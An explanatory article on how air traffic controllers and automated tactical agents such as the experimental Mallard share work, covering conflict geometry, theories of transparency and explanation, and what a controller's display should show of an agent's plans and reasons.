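# Human-machine teaming in real-time air traffic control: what controllers need to see of an automated agent's plans, and when they need its reasons

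## How a sector is controlled and how an agent could share the work

Air traffic control keeps aircraft from colliding and moves them through shared airspace without needless delay. A controller watches a radar display, predicts which aircraft will come too close to one another, and tells the pilots to climb, descend, turn or change speed. Several groups are now building automated tactical agents, programs that plan these instructions for the aircraft in a block of airspace and either propose them to the controller or issue them. In human-machine teaming, a controller and an agent do the job together. This depends heavily on what the controller can see of the agent's plans, and on whether the agent's reasons are available when the controller needs them.

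### Sectors, controllers and clearances

Air traffic service providers divide their airspace into sectors, which are blocks with fixed geographical boundaries. Lower and upper airspace have separate sectors. In *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, an observational study of two UK operations rooms, Procter and Rouncefield (2026) note that each sector has its own traffic characteristics and that controllers must train and qualify on a sector before controlling it.

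Two people often run a sector together. The tactical controller talks to the aircraft and keeps them apart over the next few minutes. The planner agrees with neighbouring sectors how each aircraft will enter and leave. According to *Executive and Planner Controller*, an article in SKYbrary, an online aviation safety reference, the planner also looks ahead for conflicts and drafts a plan, which the tactical controller may follow, discuss or change, and each watches the other's work for mistakes. The split is flexible. Under *Section 10. Team Position Responsibilities*, part of the US Federal Aviation Administration's rules for controllers, the whole team is responsible for the sector whether one, two or three people are working it. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, a European air traffic research partnership, describes a variant in which one planner supports two tactical controllers.

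An agent would join a team that already has habits about how much to say. Procter and Rouncefield found that controllers rely on unspoken agreements and shortcuts when working beside a colleague they know well, but control more formally and make their intentions more explicit when the colleague is newly qualified.

The controller directs aircraft through clearances, which are instructions to take a new heading, level, speed or route. Clearances must preserve the separation minimum, the least distance allowed between two aircraft. In en-route airspace, two aircraft typically must be either 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. The figures vary with place and equipment. The FAA's *Section 5. Radar Separation* sets 5 miles for the main US en-route system below about 60,000 feet and 10 miles above that, but allows 3 miles in some lower airspace where surveillance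 is good enough. Above 29,000 feet, Airservices Australia's *separation standards* double the vertical minimum to 2,000 feet, except where special rules for reduced separation apply.

A conflict is a predicted breach of the minimum, and finding one takes more skill than solving it. SKYbrary's *Conflict Detection* describes the usual routine, in which controllers look for aircraft at the same level, discard the pairs that clearly cannot meet, and measure the rest. In its worked example, one aircraft is 100 miles from the point where two tracks cross and flies at 400 knots, so it will arrive in 15 minutes. The other has 20 miles further to go but flies 60 knots faster, so it gains a mile a minute. When the first aircraft reaches the crossing, the second is 5 miles short of it, exactly at the minimum, but the distance between them is still shrinking. The closest point of approach (CPA), the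 moment at which two aircraft are nearest and their distance then, comes a little later and is below 5 miles. If the tracks cross at right angles, the CPA is about 3.3 miles, some 20 seconds after the first aircraft has passed the crossing. The controller therefore has to act, even though checking only the crossing point would have suggested that the aircraft were just far enough apart.

The legal objectives of air traffic control in the UK CAA's *SERA.7001 General* start with preventing collisions and also include expediting traffic and keeping it orderly. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, explain what the last two mean in practice. Keeping traffic orderly means giving few clearances, which reduces work for both controller and pilot, and expediting it means getting aircraft through the sector quickly. An agent can keep all aircraft at least 5 miles apart and still control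 badly by these standards if it issues many small corrections or sends an aircraft on a long detour when a short one would do.

The next sector limits the choice further. The controllers of the two sectors agree on the level and heading at which an aircraft will cross the boundary. This agreement is called a coordination, and controllers consider it bad work not to deliver the aircraft as agreed. Without one, FAA rules require US controllers in most en-route airspace to keep aircraft 2.5 miles inside the boundary. If the neighbouring controller does the same, aircraft on either side stay the full 5 miles apart.

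### What a tactical plan contains

SKYbrary's article on the two controllers follows one flight through a sector. IVB995 arrives at flight level 320 (about 32,000 feet), and its crew wants level 400. Another aircraft, ABC123, is already at 400 and will leave the sector over the same point, FIREX, so the planner sets an exit level of 380. A third, DJK0905, crosses the route at 360, so the planner advises climbing only to 340 at first. The table lists the elements of that first step.

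| Element | What it covers | First step for IVB995 |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft concerned | The aircraft to be cleared, and the relevant aircraft: other traffic that materially limits what it can do | IVB995; DJK0905 and ABC123 |
| Type of manoeuvre | Change of level, speed or heading, a direct route, or a set rate of climb or descent | Climb |
| Value | The figure or place named in the clearance | Level 340 |
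| Moment of issue | A time, or a condition to wait for | First radio contact |
| Expected CPA | How near the aircraft will come, and when | 2,000 feet below DJK0905 |
| Return to route or level | What ends the restriction | Further climb once DJK0905 is no longer in the way |
| Exit conditions | What the next sector expects | Level 380 at FIREX |

The plan changes three times. The tactical controller sees that IVB995 is climbing fast and, with the planner's agreement, clears it on to 380. The planner then gets the next sector to approve a more direct route, and once IVB995 is safely apart from ABC123, the tactical controller clears it to 400 after all. Such changes are unremarkable between people who sit side by side, but they are harder to follow on a screen that redraws itself. A presentation by the Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre (MUAC), which handles high-altitude traffic over the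 Low Countries and part of Germany, lists stable solutions among the requirements for the centre's own planned agent.

The type of manoeuvre determines how much work follows the clearance, and SKYbrary's *Conflict Solving* describes the trade-offs. A speed change disturbs the flight least, but it takes time to open a gap, and the controller must keep checking that the pilot is complying and that the wind has not altered the result. A new heading solves almost any conflict, but it lengthens the flight and requires another instruction to bring the aircraft back to its route. A direct route needs only one message and may shorten the flight, although it often requires the next sector's consent and can create a new conflict. A display that shows the new heading but not the return to route omits the second instruction the controller will have to give.

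The moment of issue need not be a clock time. Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, describe an experimental rule-based agent called Mallard, whose basic unit of planning has three parts:

P = ⟨trigger condition, action, completion condition⟩

Mallard issues the action only when the trigger holds, such as when two aircraft are more than 5 miles apart laterally, and then monitors the completion condition to confirm that the aircraft has complied. Completing one step often triggers the next. If the wind slows an aircraft, the step happens later and the plan remains valid. The display could show either the condition, which is exact but takes longer to read, or a predicted time, which is easy to read but may become inaccurate.

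Expected CPA has a similar problem, because predictions are less certain further ahead. For traffic to count as conflict-free, MUAC requires a separation of 5 miles now, 6 miles one minute ahead and 8 miles eight minutes ahead. A predicted gap of 7 miles would be enough at one minute but not at eight, so the controller needs the time as well as the distance to judge it.

Agents also differ in how far ahead they plan. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) notes that some rule-based agents work out only the next instruction, while an agent that searches among alternatives may plan the whole flight through the sector. If asked to "show the plan", the first kind would give one instruction and the second a full trajectory. Planning a flight to meet an exit condition is also different from agreeing that condition with the neighbouring sector. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of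 AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme for testing agents in a simulated sector where the coordination is fixed beforehand, so the scheme does not test negotiation with neighbours.

### Three ways to share the work

In the most cautious arrangement, the agent proposes a solution to a conflict, called an advisory, and the controller accepts, changes or rejects it. The controller needs enough information to check the proposal against the traffic while there is still time to act on it. De Rooij, Tisza and Borst (2024) argue in *Flight-Based Control Allocation* that checking whether a computer's solution is feasible can take as long as finding one's own, or longer, and they compare the controller's position to that of an experienced controller sitting beside a trainee. They add that controllers accept such advice more readily when it matches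 their own style, a property called strategic conformance.

The agent may instead control the sector while the controller supervises and steps in when necessary. The controller then needs to see upcoming clearances early enough to stop them, and to recognise when the traffic is becoming more than the agent can handle. People who only watch are known to lose track of the traffic. De Rooij and colleagues list the problems as poorer situation awareness (perceiving the traffic, understanding it and foreseeing what it will do), sudden peaks of work, boredom and fading skills. Procter and Rouncefield, in *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, also worry about fading skills and note that UK controllers must spend at least 14 hours a month controlling to keep their qualification.

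De Rooij and colleagues prefer a third arrangement, in which the controller and the agent each have full control of some of the flights in the same airspace. The controller then needs to know what the agent intends for any of its flights that could meet the controller's own, and whose flight will move if they do. The advantage of working in parallel is that neither has to redo the other's thinking, but this advantage shrinks where their flights interact. De Rooij and colleagues expect controllers to have a poorer picture of the flights they have handed over, so a conflict between one of those and one of their own could take more time and effort to solve by hand. It therefore matters a lot which flights the agent gets. The doctoral thesis *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control* (2025) reports that a flight's complexity, as controllers rate it, comes mostly from its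 possible interactions with other flights. If so, the flights that are easiest to hand over are also the ones the controller needs to know least about, at least until something changes.

A single system can combine these arrangements. EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet* describes a future system at Maastricht that will show the controller the conflict-free solutions, propose the best of them, and carry them out alone under certain conditions, such as night traffic. MUAC's presentation gives the longer-term aim as fully automating separation in basic situations and supporting the controller in complex ones. A controller in such a centre might approve one aircraft's climb and only watch another's within the same few minutes, and need different information for each.

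### Intent, rationale and the word "transparency"

Intent is what the agent plans to do, to which aircraft, and when. Rationale is why it chose this plan over another. For example, "IVB995 to level 340 on first contact" is intent. The rationale is that DJK0905 crosses at 360 and nobody can yet count on a fast climb. A trained controller who sees the intent beside the traffic will often work out the rationale. The controller needs the agent to state its reasons when they can't work them out, either because the plan looks odd or because it depends on something that is not on the screen.

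Highlighting the relevant aircraft falls between the two. It shows which traffic shaped the plan, but not why the agent chose a climb over a turn. Which aircraft are highlighted also depends on the agent. Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, studied two agents from Project Bluebird, a British research programme. The rule-based agent highlights any aircraft that risks a loss of separation with the selected flight. The other agent, which optimises plans jointly, also highlights aircraft that matter only because they constrain the first group.

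The true reason for an agent's plan may be less satisfying than a controller hopes. Mallard tries a ranked list of standard solutions and stops at the first that yields a safe plan for the whole sector. If a controller asks why it did not use a solution further down the list, the accurate answer may be that Mallard never tried that solution. In that case, any account of the solution's drawbacks would be invented after the fact, even if it sounded sensible.

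The literature does not agree on what transparency, explainability and interpretability mean. Procter, De Ath and colleagues treat transparency as a combination of explainability (how an agent decides) and interpretability (why it does). A draft taxonomy of AI risk from NIST (2021), the US standards institute, ties transparency to whether the output is sufficient to evaluate compliance, explainability to whether people can easily understand how the model operates, and interpretability to whether the output can support a meaningful decision. Guidance from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's institute for data science and AI, uses interpretability to cover both how and why, and treats it as part of transparency. Kent and colleagues mostly use "transparent" and "interpretable" to describe the algorithm, regardless of what appears on the screen.

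Transparency here means how much the controller's display shows of the agent's view of the traffic, its plan, its reasons and its limits. An explanation is narrower. It gives the reasons for one particular decision, whether the display offers them at once, on request or afterwards. A display that draws every planned track and marks the relevant aircraft is fairly transparent even if it explains nothing. A display can also explain one clearance at length and still not be very transparent, if it hides the next five.

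### Over-trust and overload

Over-trust is relying on the agent in cases where its output should have been checked or rejected. A controller may be right to think highly of the agent in general and still over-trust it in particular cases. One controller told Procter and Rouncefield, for *Trustworthy AI*, that a current tool was right about 90% of the time and that they had learned from experience where to be careful with the rest. UK controllers are trained never to rely on a tool alone. Their protection is knowing which 10% of outputs to doubt, and a display can help with that only if errors look different from sound plans.

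Overload occurs when a controller has more work and information to handle than time or attention allows. Information meant to help can cause it. Another controller in the same study described a tool that flagged many potential conflicts for an aircraft due to climb. At least half were never real, so users had to "get good at weeding out the spurious conflict alerts". Accurate information also takes effort to interpret. When Procter, De Ath and colleagues showed controllers an agent's complete plans for a flight and the traffic around it, the controllers saw the benefit, but one called the information "a lot to interpret".

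Designers face a trade-off between these two dangers. If the display shows too little, the controller cannot tell a faulty plan from a good one and has no grounds for stopping it. If it shows too much, reading about the agent takes time away from managing traffic. Showing more is not a safe default, because overload can lead to over-trust when a controller who has no time to read the reasons accepts the plan anyway.

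## What theories of awareness and explanation predict

Four theories bear on how much of an agent's plan the screen should show. Situation awareness theory concerns what a person must know to act well in a changing scene. The agent-transparency model, from US Army research on robots, lists what an agent should reveal about itself. Research on contrastive explanation describes the questions people ask when something puzzles them. Ecological interface design shows the limits on how traffic can be handled and leaves the controller to judge what to do. Only ecological design has a detailed version for air traffic control, so much of what the other theories imply for controllers is still prediction. Most of the differences between the four can be seen in a single crossing conflict.

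### A crossing conflict in numbers

Aircraft A flies east and aircraft B flies north at the same level, both at 480 knots, which is 8 nautical miles a minute. B is 40 miles east and 40 miles south of A. If nobody intervenes, they meet in five minutes.

The calculation treats A as fixed and follows B's movement relative to it. Let r be B's position relative to A, and v be B's velocity relative to A. The time to the CPA and the distance at that moment are:

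t = −r·v / |v|²

d = |r + vt|

The dot product r·v is the product of the eastward parts of r and v plus the product of their northward parts. In this case, r = (40, −40). B's velocity is (0, 8) and A's is (8, 0), so v = (−8, 8). That makes r·v = −640 and |v|² = 128, so t = 640/128 = 5 minutes. In that time B moves (−40, 40) relative to A, which cancels r, so d = 0.

Suppose A turns right by 10° at once. Its velocity becomes (7.88, −1.39), v becomes (−7.88, 9.39), and the CPA is about 4.9 miles after 4.6 minutes, just under the minimum. A 15° turn gives about 7.4 miles after 4.4 minutes. Because the two speeds are equal, turning A by an angle θ rotates the relative velocity by θ/2, so d = 56.6 × sin(θ/2), where 56.6 miles is the present distance between the aircraft. The smallest turn that meets the minimum is a little over 10°. All these figures assume straight flight at constant speed, no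 wind and an instant turn.

A left turn of the same size gives exactly the same distance, but A passes ahead of B instead of behind it, and with a 15° turn the CPA comes later, after 5.8 minutes. Turning B instead of A would also work. An agent that proposes "A, right 15°" has therefore picked one of several safe plans, and the geometry explains the size of the turn much better than its direction.

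### Awareness now, understanding later

Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher, divides situation awareness into three levels, which are perception, understanding and projection. In the crossing, the controller perceives two aircraft with their tracks, levels and speeds, understands that they are in conflict, and projects a CPA of zero in five minutes. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US review written with military operations in mind, cites 47 studies from various fields in which awareness predicted performance. These studies are good evidence that awareness matters, but they do not show which display produces it.

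Working with an agent gives the controller more to be aware of. Endsley (2023) distinguishes awareness of the task, of the agent, and of the teamwork between controller and agent in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*. For the crossing, awareness of the agent includes which data it is using, what it is about to do, and how well it can handle traffic like this. Awareness of the teamwork includes knowing whether the controller or the agent will turn A. Each team member needs only the awareness their own responsibilities require, so the theory does not require every screen to show everything in the agent.

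Endsley's later work, *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, distinguishes transparency from explanation, which designers often put in the same window. In this account, transparency concerns the present and near future and supports awareness, while explanation mostly looks back and builds a mental model, a person's working idea of how the agent behaves. The National Academies committee applied the distinction to work under time pressure. It expects people in such settings to decide mainly from what the display shows in real time, and explanations mainly to help them understand the agent better on later occasions. The committee allows for explanations before a decision when there is time to take them in.

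For the crossing, this view predicts that the controller needs to see A's planned track and the expected CPA on the screen now. An explanation of how the agent ranks turns against climbs would help more in training or after the shift. A controller who has learned that the agent tends to route aircraft behind crossing traffic will not need to ask about it at the next crossing. If the agent's behavior changes as it learns, that knowledge goes out of date, and Endsley argues that the live display then matters even more.

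The weakness of this approach is the length of its list. Endsley wants the user to see what the system perceives, how it interprets that, what it projects, its mode, goals, present and expected performance, and planned actions, and how far to rely on each assessment. Showing all of this for every flight in a busy sector would itself overload the controller. The National Academies committee acknowledges that nobody yet knows which of these items are most valuable in real time.

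### Which parts of the agent's thinking to reveal

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, turned Endsley's levels into a specification for displays. Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed action, such as "A right 15° now" in the crossing. Level 2 covers its reasoning and the constraints it considered, such as "10° would be too little because of B". Level 3 covers the outcome it expects and how uncertain that outcome is, such as "7.4 miles in 4.4 minutes, perhaps a mile less if the wind shifts".

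Unlike Endsley's levels, which build on one another, the levels of the transparency model are independent. Chen and colleagues suggest that when time is short, an operator may need only the proposed action and the projected outcome. This predicts that in tactical control, a controller can still make an adequate decision without the agent's reasoning.

Chen and colleagues do not expect trust to rise with transparency. If the display reveals that the agent is unreliable, trust should fall. The aim is for controllers to accept good plans and reject bad ones. They also expect more information to mean more work, although the agent can offset some of it by doing calculations that the person would otherwise do. For example, it can show the expected CPA, which few people can work out in their heads from the formula above.

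Most tests of the model use simulated military tasks. In an experiment by Mercado and colleagues, summarised in the National Academies review, people judged an agent's plans for unmanned vehicles. Adding the agent's reasoning raised correct acceptance by 11% and correct rejection by 12%. Adding projected outcomes and uncertainty raised correct acceptance by only another 2%, but correct rejection by another 14%. The participants were college students and the task did not involve separating aircraft, so the results may not carry over to air traffic control. If they do, projected outcomes would be especially useful for catching bad plans.

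It is less clear whether extra information slows people down. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a later review of work on the model, reports that it did not in Mercado's experiment but did in a close replication. The review also describes an agent that recommended route changes for a convoy. Giving a reason such as "dense fog ahead" made people less complacent when they knew little about the alternative route. Adding the age of the report ("1 hour") undid this improvement, perhaps because people did not know how to interpret it.

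None of this tests the prediction that matters most for a controller. The vehicle-planning experiments added the levels in order, so no group saw the action and the outcome without the reasoning. Chen and colleagues describe a study by Bass and colleagues that is closer to air traffic control and offers a hint. A graphic of the uncertainty in aircraft speed and heading helped people more than the system's probability estimate did, even when the estimate came with the logic behind it. Adding the projected path to the graphic did not significantly improve accuracy.

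### "Why this and not that?"

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) reviews what philosophers and psychologists have learned about how people explain things to each other. Its central finding is that people who ask why something happened are nearly always asking why it happened instead of what they expected. They tend to ask when something surprises them, and they want one or two relevant causes, not the complete chain.

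The comparison decides what counts as an answer. "Because of B" is a perfectly good reply to a controller who wonders why A is turning at all. It is useless to one who wonders why A is turning right and not left, because B is there in both cases. Miller takes from the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber a sorting of such questions that fits air traffic control well:

- Within one flight: why turn A right and not left?
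- Between flights: why turn A and leave B alone?
- Over time: why does the plan say 15° when a minute ago it said 10°?

Redrawing an agent's plan on the display will prompt controllers to ask why the plan is different now, and the agent can answer only if it keeps a record of the earlier plan.

This account predicts that explanations displayed all the time will mostly be unhelpful. A controller has no question when the plan matches what they would have done, and when it doesn't, a general explanation will often miss the point that puzzles them. A short answer to the controller's question should be quicker to read than a full explanation and is usually easier to produce, a point Miller reports from the philosopher Peter Lipton. *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues, 2025) similarly concludes that an explanation for controllers should cover why the agent didn't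 choose the options they had in mind, especially during training and early use.

The agent has to know which option the controller had in mind. People infer this from wording and tone, but a controller could point to the left turn on the screen. The agent could then calculate many of its answers. If another aircraft, C, is north of A's route, the reply might be "left 15° passes 3 miles from C". If C isn't there, the only true reply may be that the agent, like Mallard, stopped at the first solution that worked. Miller would call an account of the right turn's merits a justification, not an explanation of how the system reached its decision. Controllers will sometimes want the justification too.

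Showing a fluent reason beside every advisory could also make over-trust worse. The National Academies review cites studies in which explanations led people to rely too much on automation, and others in which explanations raised trust without telling people anything new.

### Showing the limits and leaving the choice open

Ecological interface design bases a display on the constraints of the work. Borst, Mulder and colleagues at Delft University of Technology have applied it to air traffic control, with displays that show the boundaries set by physics, aircraft performance and procedures. Any action inside those boundaries is acceptable, so controllers can use the same display to judge their own idea, a colleague's or an agent's without first understanding how anyone arrived at it.

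The best-known example is the solution space diagram. Zou, Lyu and Borst (2026), in *Solution Space Path Planning*, describe it as a picture of heading and speed constraints around the selected aircraft's own velocity. For aircraft A, the construction goes like this:

1. Draw A's velocity as an arrow from a central point, with its direction showing the heading and its length the speed.
2. Around the same point, draw one circle for A's lowest usable speed and another for its highest. Each point in the ring between them is a heading and speed that A could fly.
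3. On a map, draw two lines from A that just touch a circle of 5 miles around B. If A's velocity relative to B points between these lines, A will pass within 5 miles of B. In the crossing, the lines lie about 5° either side of the direct line from A to B.
4. Move the tip of this wedge to the end of B's velocity arrow in the diagram. This converts relative velocities into headings and speeds for A. Shade the part of the wedge that falls inside the ring.
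5. Repeat for the other aircraft. The unshaded part of the ring is the solution space.

For the crossing, the shading covers headings from about 080° to 100° at the present speed, and speeds from about 400 to 575 knots on the present heading. If A can fly only between 440 and 500 knots at its level, no speed change will solve the conflict, and the controller can see this at a glance because the shading spans the full width of the ring. An agent's proposal would appear as a point in the diagram. The 10° turn would lie just inside the shaded area and the 15° turn clearly outside it.

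The open area also roughly indicates how hard the traffic is to manage. *Empirical exploration of air traffic and human dynamics in terminal airspaces* (2017) bases a measure of perceived complexity on the relative size of the solution space. A controller supervising an agent might watch for that space to shrink, as a sign that few solutions remain.

The diagram shows which headings and speeds are clear now, but not when A can return to its route, and the basic version does not cover changes of level. Its designer must also decide how far ahead it should look, since a wedge can include a conflict that is half an hour away. Zou and colleagues describe two related displays that address some of these limits. One marks the conflict zones along the planned track. The other shows where the controller could place a single extra waypoint so that the aircraft avoids the conflict and then rejoins its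 route. They acknowledge that such displays don't necessarily make control more efficient, and that a single waypoint may be a poor answer to several conflicts at once.

They propose building the planning algorithm on the solution space too, so that the agent searches the same kind of space that the controller sees. For a Dutch sector, the algorithm finds a path in under 4 milliseconds on average, fast enough for a controller to try a left turn and see the consequences immediately. This would answer many of Miller's "why not?" questions without any text. They did not test whether controllers find the resulting plans easier to understand.

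### Ten seconds of reading

Suppose the agent proposes turning A right by 15°. The intent tells the controller which aircraft will turn, when, by how much and, if the display includes it, that the CPA will be 7.4 miles. That is enough to see that the plan is safe against B, but not whether a smaller turn would have been enough. The rationale could add that a 10° turn leaves only 4.9 miles and that a left turn would pass too close to C. The solution space would show both facts, because the shading would reach past 100° on the right and C's wedge would block the left. Without C, it would show two equally good openings but not why the agent preferred one.

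At an ordinary reading speed, a controller can read about 40 words of the rationale in ten seconds. In that time, each aircraft flies 1.3 miles and the distance between them shrinks by 1.9 miles. If the controller issues the 15° turn ten seconds late, the CPA falls from 7.4 to 7.1 miles. The same delay reduces the CPA by much more when the aircraft are closer together.

| Time until A and B would meet | Smallest turn that keeps 5 miles | Smallest turn ten seconds later |
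|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 10.1° | 10.5° |
| 3 minutes | 16.9° | 17.9° |
| 2 minutes | 25.5° | 27.9° |
| 1 minute | 52.5° | 64.1° |

At five minutes the delay matters little, and a controller with nothing else to do could take the time to read. At one minute it matters a great deal, and the true figures are worse because a real aircraft needs time to turn. Safety margins tighten the limits further. If MUAC's sliding requirement rises evenly between one and eight minutes ahead, the 15° turn needs a CPA of about 7 miles to count as conflict-free, and a 20-second delay uses up its spare distance. The calculation also leaves out the rest of the sector, which the controller isn't watching while reading about A.

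### Where the theories disagree about the default display

All four approaches would allow a brief statement of intent on the screen, but they differ on what should go with it. Endsley's work favours adding the projected outcome and the agent's current limits, and keeping most reasons for training and debriefing. The agent-transparency model allows the same short display under time pressure but adds the reasoning when there is room for it. Miller's account favours giving no standing reasons, only a specific answer when the controller asks. Ecological design puts the limits on the screen first and treats the agent's plan as one point among many. The National Academies review also records a more sceptical position, that people in demanding work will be too busy to evaluate an automated system, so they must learn about it beforehand or afterwards.

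Changing the order in which a display presents information could test some of these views against each other. Endsley notes that people tend to anchor on a system's recommendation and then look for information about whether to agree. An experimenter could show one group of controllers the agent's plan immediately and show another group the solution space for a few seconds first. Some of the plans would be deliberately safe but clumsy. If the second group rejected more of the clumsy plans and took only slightly longer, that would favour showing the solution space first. If both groups did equally well, the simpler display would be enough.

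An experiment could test whether reasons can wait for a request by having controllers state their own solution before they see the agent's. Miller's account predicts that controllers will ask for reasons mostly when the agent's plan differs from their own. A faulty plan that looks ordinary is a harder case, because it surprises nobody, so nobody asks for the explanation that could expose the fault. If controllers who always saw the agent's reasons caught such plans and controllers who had to press a "why?" button did not, the case for showing reasons by default would become much stronger, at least where there is time to read them.

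Testing Endsley's distinction between present awareness and later understanding would require a longer trial. After several weeks, controllers who had reviewed the agent's explanations in debriefings should predict its next clearance in unfamiliar traffic better than controllers who had not, even with the explanations switched off. If giving reasons during live control produced the same gain without slowing controllers down, the distinction would be less useful.

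Some faults would go unnoticed even with several of these displays. If the agent has the wrong level for B, its plan, its projected CPA and a solution space drawn from the same data will all be wrong in the same way, so comparing them will not reveal the error. An experiment with that fault would show whether controllers also need to see the data the agent is using, as Endsley proposes, or can rely on their own checks against the radar and pilots' reports.

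## A worked design for showing a plan and recording its reasons

Kent and colleagues describe Mallard, an experimental Project Bluebird agent, and propose in unusual detail how to separate a plan from its reasons. The controller would see the plan by default, and the software would store the reasons for anyone who asks. When the paper appeared in January 2026, the researchers had built Mallard's main parts and tried them on a few simple exercises. They had prototyped the displays but had not yet evaluated them with controllers.

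### From a baseline plan to a safe one

Mallard works only in systemised airspace, where aircraft follow fixed, satellite-guided routes and controllers rarely need to devise headings. Each route has a parallel lane on each side, 3.5 nautical miles away. The agent therefore chooses among a few lanes, levels and speeds instead of dozens of possible headings. If severe weather makes the routes unusable, control goes back to people or to other tools.

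The planning cycle repeats every few seconds. Mallard first draws up a baseline plan for every aircraft that is in the sector or due within 15 minutes, ignoring conflicts. In this plan, the aircraft climbs to its preferred level, follows its route and starts down as late as its exit condition allows. Mallard then simulates all these plans together for up to an hour ahead. It repeats the simulation with different winds and slower pilots, and it also tests a radio failure in which every aircraft flies on for 15 minutes under its last clearance. Any pair that loses separation in any of these runs counts as a conflict.

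Because of the radio test, Mallard may act on a conflict that nobody expects to happen. Suppose an aircraft is due to descend well before it would meet another aircraft at its current level. The plan is safe if the descent clearance gets through, but not if the radio fails first, so Mallard changes it. The change could look unnecessary on the screen.

Mallard takes the earliest conflict first and classifies it by the geometry at the CPA. Four combinations of level, climbing and descending flight, three of heading (head-on, crossing or parallel) and three of relative speed make 36 classes. Each class has a ranked list of solutions based on controllers' expertise. The published library starts with lane changes for head-on traffic, followed by a descent, a climb, an exchange of levels, and matched speeds with one aircraft trailing the other.

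To apply a solution, Mallard finds the planned action that led to the conflict, replaces only that part of the two flight plans and simulates the whole sector again. It then tries to resolve any conflict that remains or has newly appeared. If it gets stuck, it undoes the latest change and tries the next solution on the list, a method called backtracking search. Once it has moved an aircraft to the right, it may move it further right but not back to the left until the danger has passed. This stops the plan from switching back and forth between two solutions, but it also means that the true answer to "why not left?" may be an earlier change.

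The search goes at most three changes deep. With six possible solutions to each conflict, it could need 1 + 6 + 36 + 216 = 259 simulations, although it stops at the first plan that is safe for everyone. Each conflict Mallard solves uses up one level of depth, so the published algorithm could not solve four unrelated conflicts, even if each had an easy solution. Kent and colleagues chose the three-change limit during testing and note that it could be higher.

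If the search fails, Mallard sends both aircraft to unoccupied levels and alerts a human controller. This fallback abandons the agreed exit conditions, and the published algorithm doesn't simulate it first. Kent and colleagues count it as a failure in their tests. A controller who receives the alert would want to know whether Mallard found no safe plan because the traffic is difficult or because it reached its depth limit, and the alert alone would not make this clear.

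### Two aircraft head-on

Suppose two aircraft are flying towards each other on the same route and at the same level. They are 160 miles apart and each flies at 480 knots, so they will meet in ten minutes. Mallard's first choice is to move each aircraft into the lane on its own left. Since they face opposite ways, they end up on opposite sides of the route, 7 miles apart. The navigation standard for these routes, RNAV 1, allows an error of 1 mile. If both aircraft stray towards each other by that much, the distance between them is:

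7 − 1 − 1 = 5 nautical miles

This is exactly the separation minimum. Kent and colleagues describe this separation as guaranteed, although RNAV 1 requires the 1-mile accuracy for only 95% of the flight time. Satellite navigation is usually much more accurate. The lanes also help if the radio fails, because both aircraft continue along them. An aircraft on an ordinary heading would keep going in that direction, perhaps into other traffic or out of the sector.

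Returning to the centre of the route is harder to display because Mallard's planned action for the return has no clock time. Its trigger is that the two aircraft have passed each other and are far enough apart, its action is the clearance to rejoin the route, and its completion condition is that the aircraft has rejoined it. Suppose the display converts the trigger into "return in ten minutes", and both aircraft then fly 20 knots slower than expected. After ten minutes they still have almost 7 miles to go before they pass. If the controller follows the clock and turns both back by 30°, they will come within 2.7 miles of each other. The geometric trigger would delay the clearance until they had passed, 26 seconds later.

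A fixed mark on the map can also mislead. An unforecast 30-knot wind along the route speeds one aircraft up and slows the other down by the same amount. They still pass after ten minutes, but 5 miles from the expected place.

Even "after passing" may be too vague. If both aircraft have strayed inwards by a mile and turn back the instant they pass, the gap shrinks to 4.3 miles. If they turn five seconds later, it stays at 5 miles.

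A display could therefore link the return to the other aircraft, perhaps with a line between the two aircraft labelled "return once clear", and show the time only as an estimate. It should also show when a trigger is overdue. If one aircraft diverts, the two may never pass, and a countdown would keep being extended. Mallard would eventually reject the old plan because the aircraft would miss its agreed exit, but a controller who is waiting for the return needs to notice that the plan has changed.

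### What the controller sees and what stays in the record

For the head-on pair, Kent and colleagues' proposal would divide the information like this:

| Information | Head-on example | When the controller sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Planned tracks and expected action points | Left lanes now, centre of the route once clear | By default |
| Clearances ready to issue | A lane change for each aircraft | By default |
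| Conflict alert and suggested solution | Head-on in ten minutes; change lanes | By default |
| Triggers, actions and completion conditions | Passed and far enough apart; rejoin the route; back on the centreline | In the plan inspector, on request or in training |
| Conflict class | Both level, head-on, similar speeds | In the replayable history, on request or in training |
| Strategy chosen | Lane change, first on the list | In the replayable history |
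| Changes to the flight plans | New lane instructions; climbs and descents unchanged | In the replayable history |

The history lets an instructor or controller step through the agent's decisions. In one prototype view, the user drags a timeline forward to a conflict about 13 minutes away, where one aircraft would descend through the level of another. The radar picture shows their positions, and a pane below shows their levels.

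Kent and colleagues argue that controllers can check whether the planned tracks stay apart and meet the exit conditions without knowing how Mallard chose its strategy. They expect the full reasoning to be a burden during routine work. The timing of Mallard's proposals supports their view. Mallard looks for conflicts that would arise if nobody gave another instruction for 15 minutes, so many proposals should reach the controller well before they become urgent, leaving time to ask for a reason.

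Mallard's default view has a weakness, though, because it doesn't mark which aircraft influenced a decision. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, which sets out the evidence needed to trust Bluebird's simulator, agrees that an assessor watching in real time doesn't need every branch of a decision tree, but it calls for a clear sign of those aircraft. Once a solution is part of the plan and the alert has gone, the controller may see an aircraft leave the middle of its route with no obvious cause. The aircraft that influenced the decision might still be 100 miles away, and a coloured circle around it would take almost no time to read.

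Checking every planned track may also be more work than the argument suggests. Fifteen aircraft with three action points each would put 45 points on the screen, many of them moving as the predictions change. Kent and colleagues say it is still an open question how much information to show and how controllers should override the agent.

### A plan that looks safe

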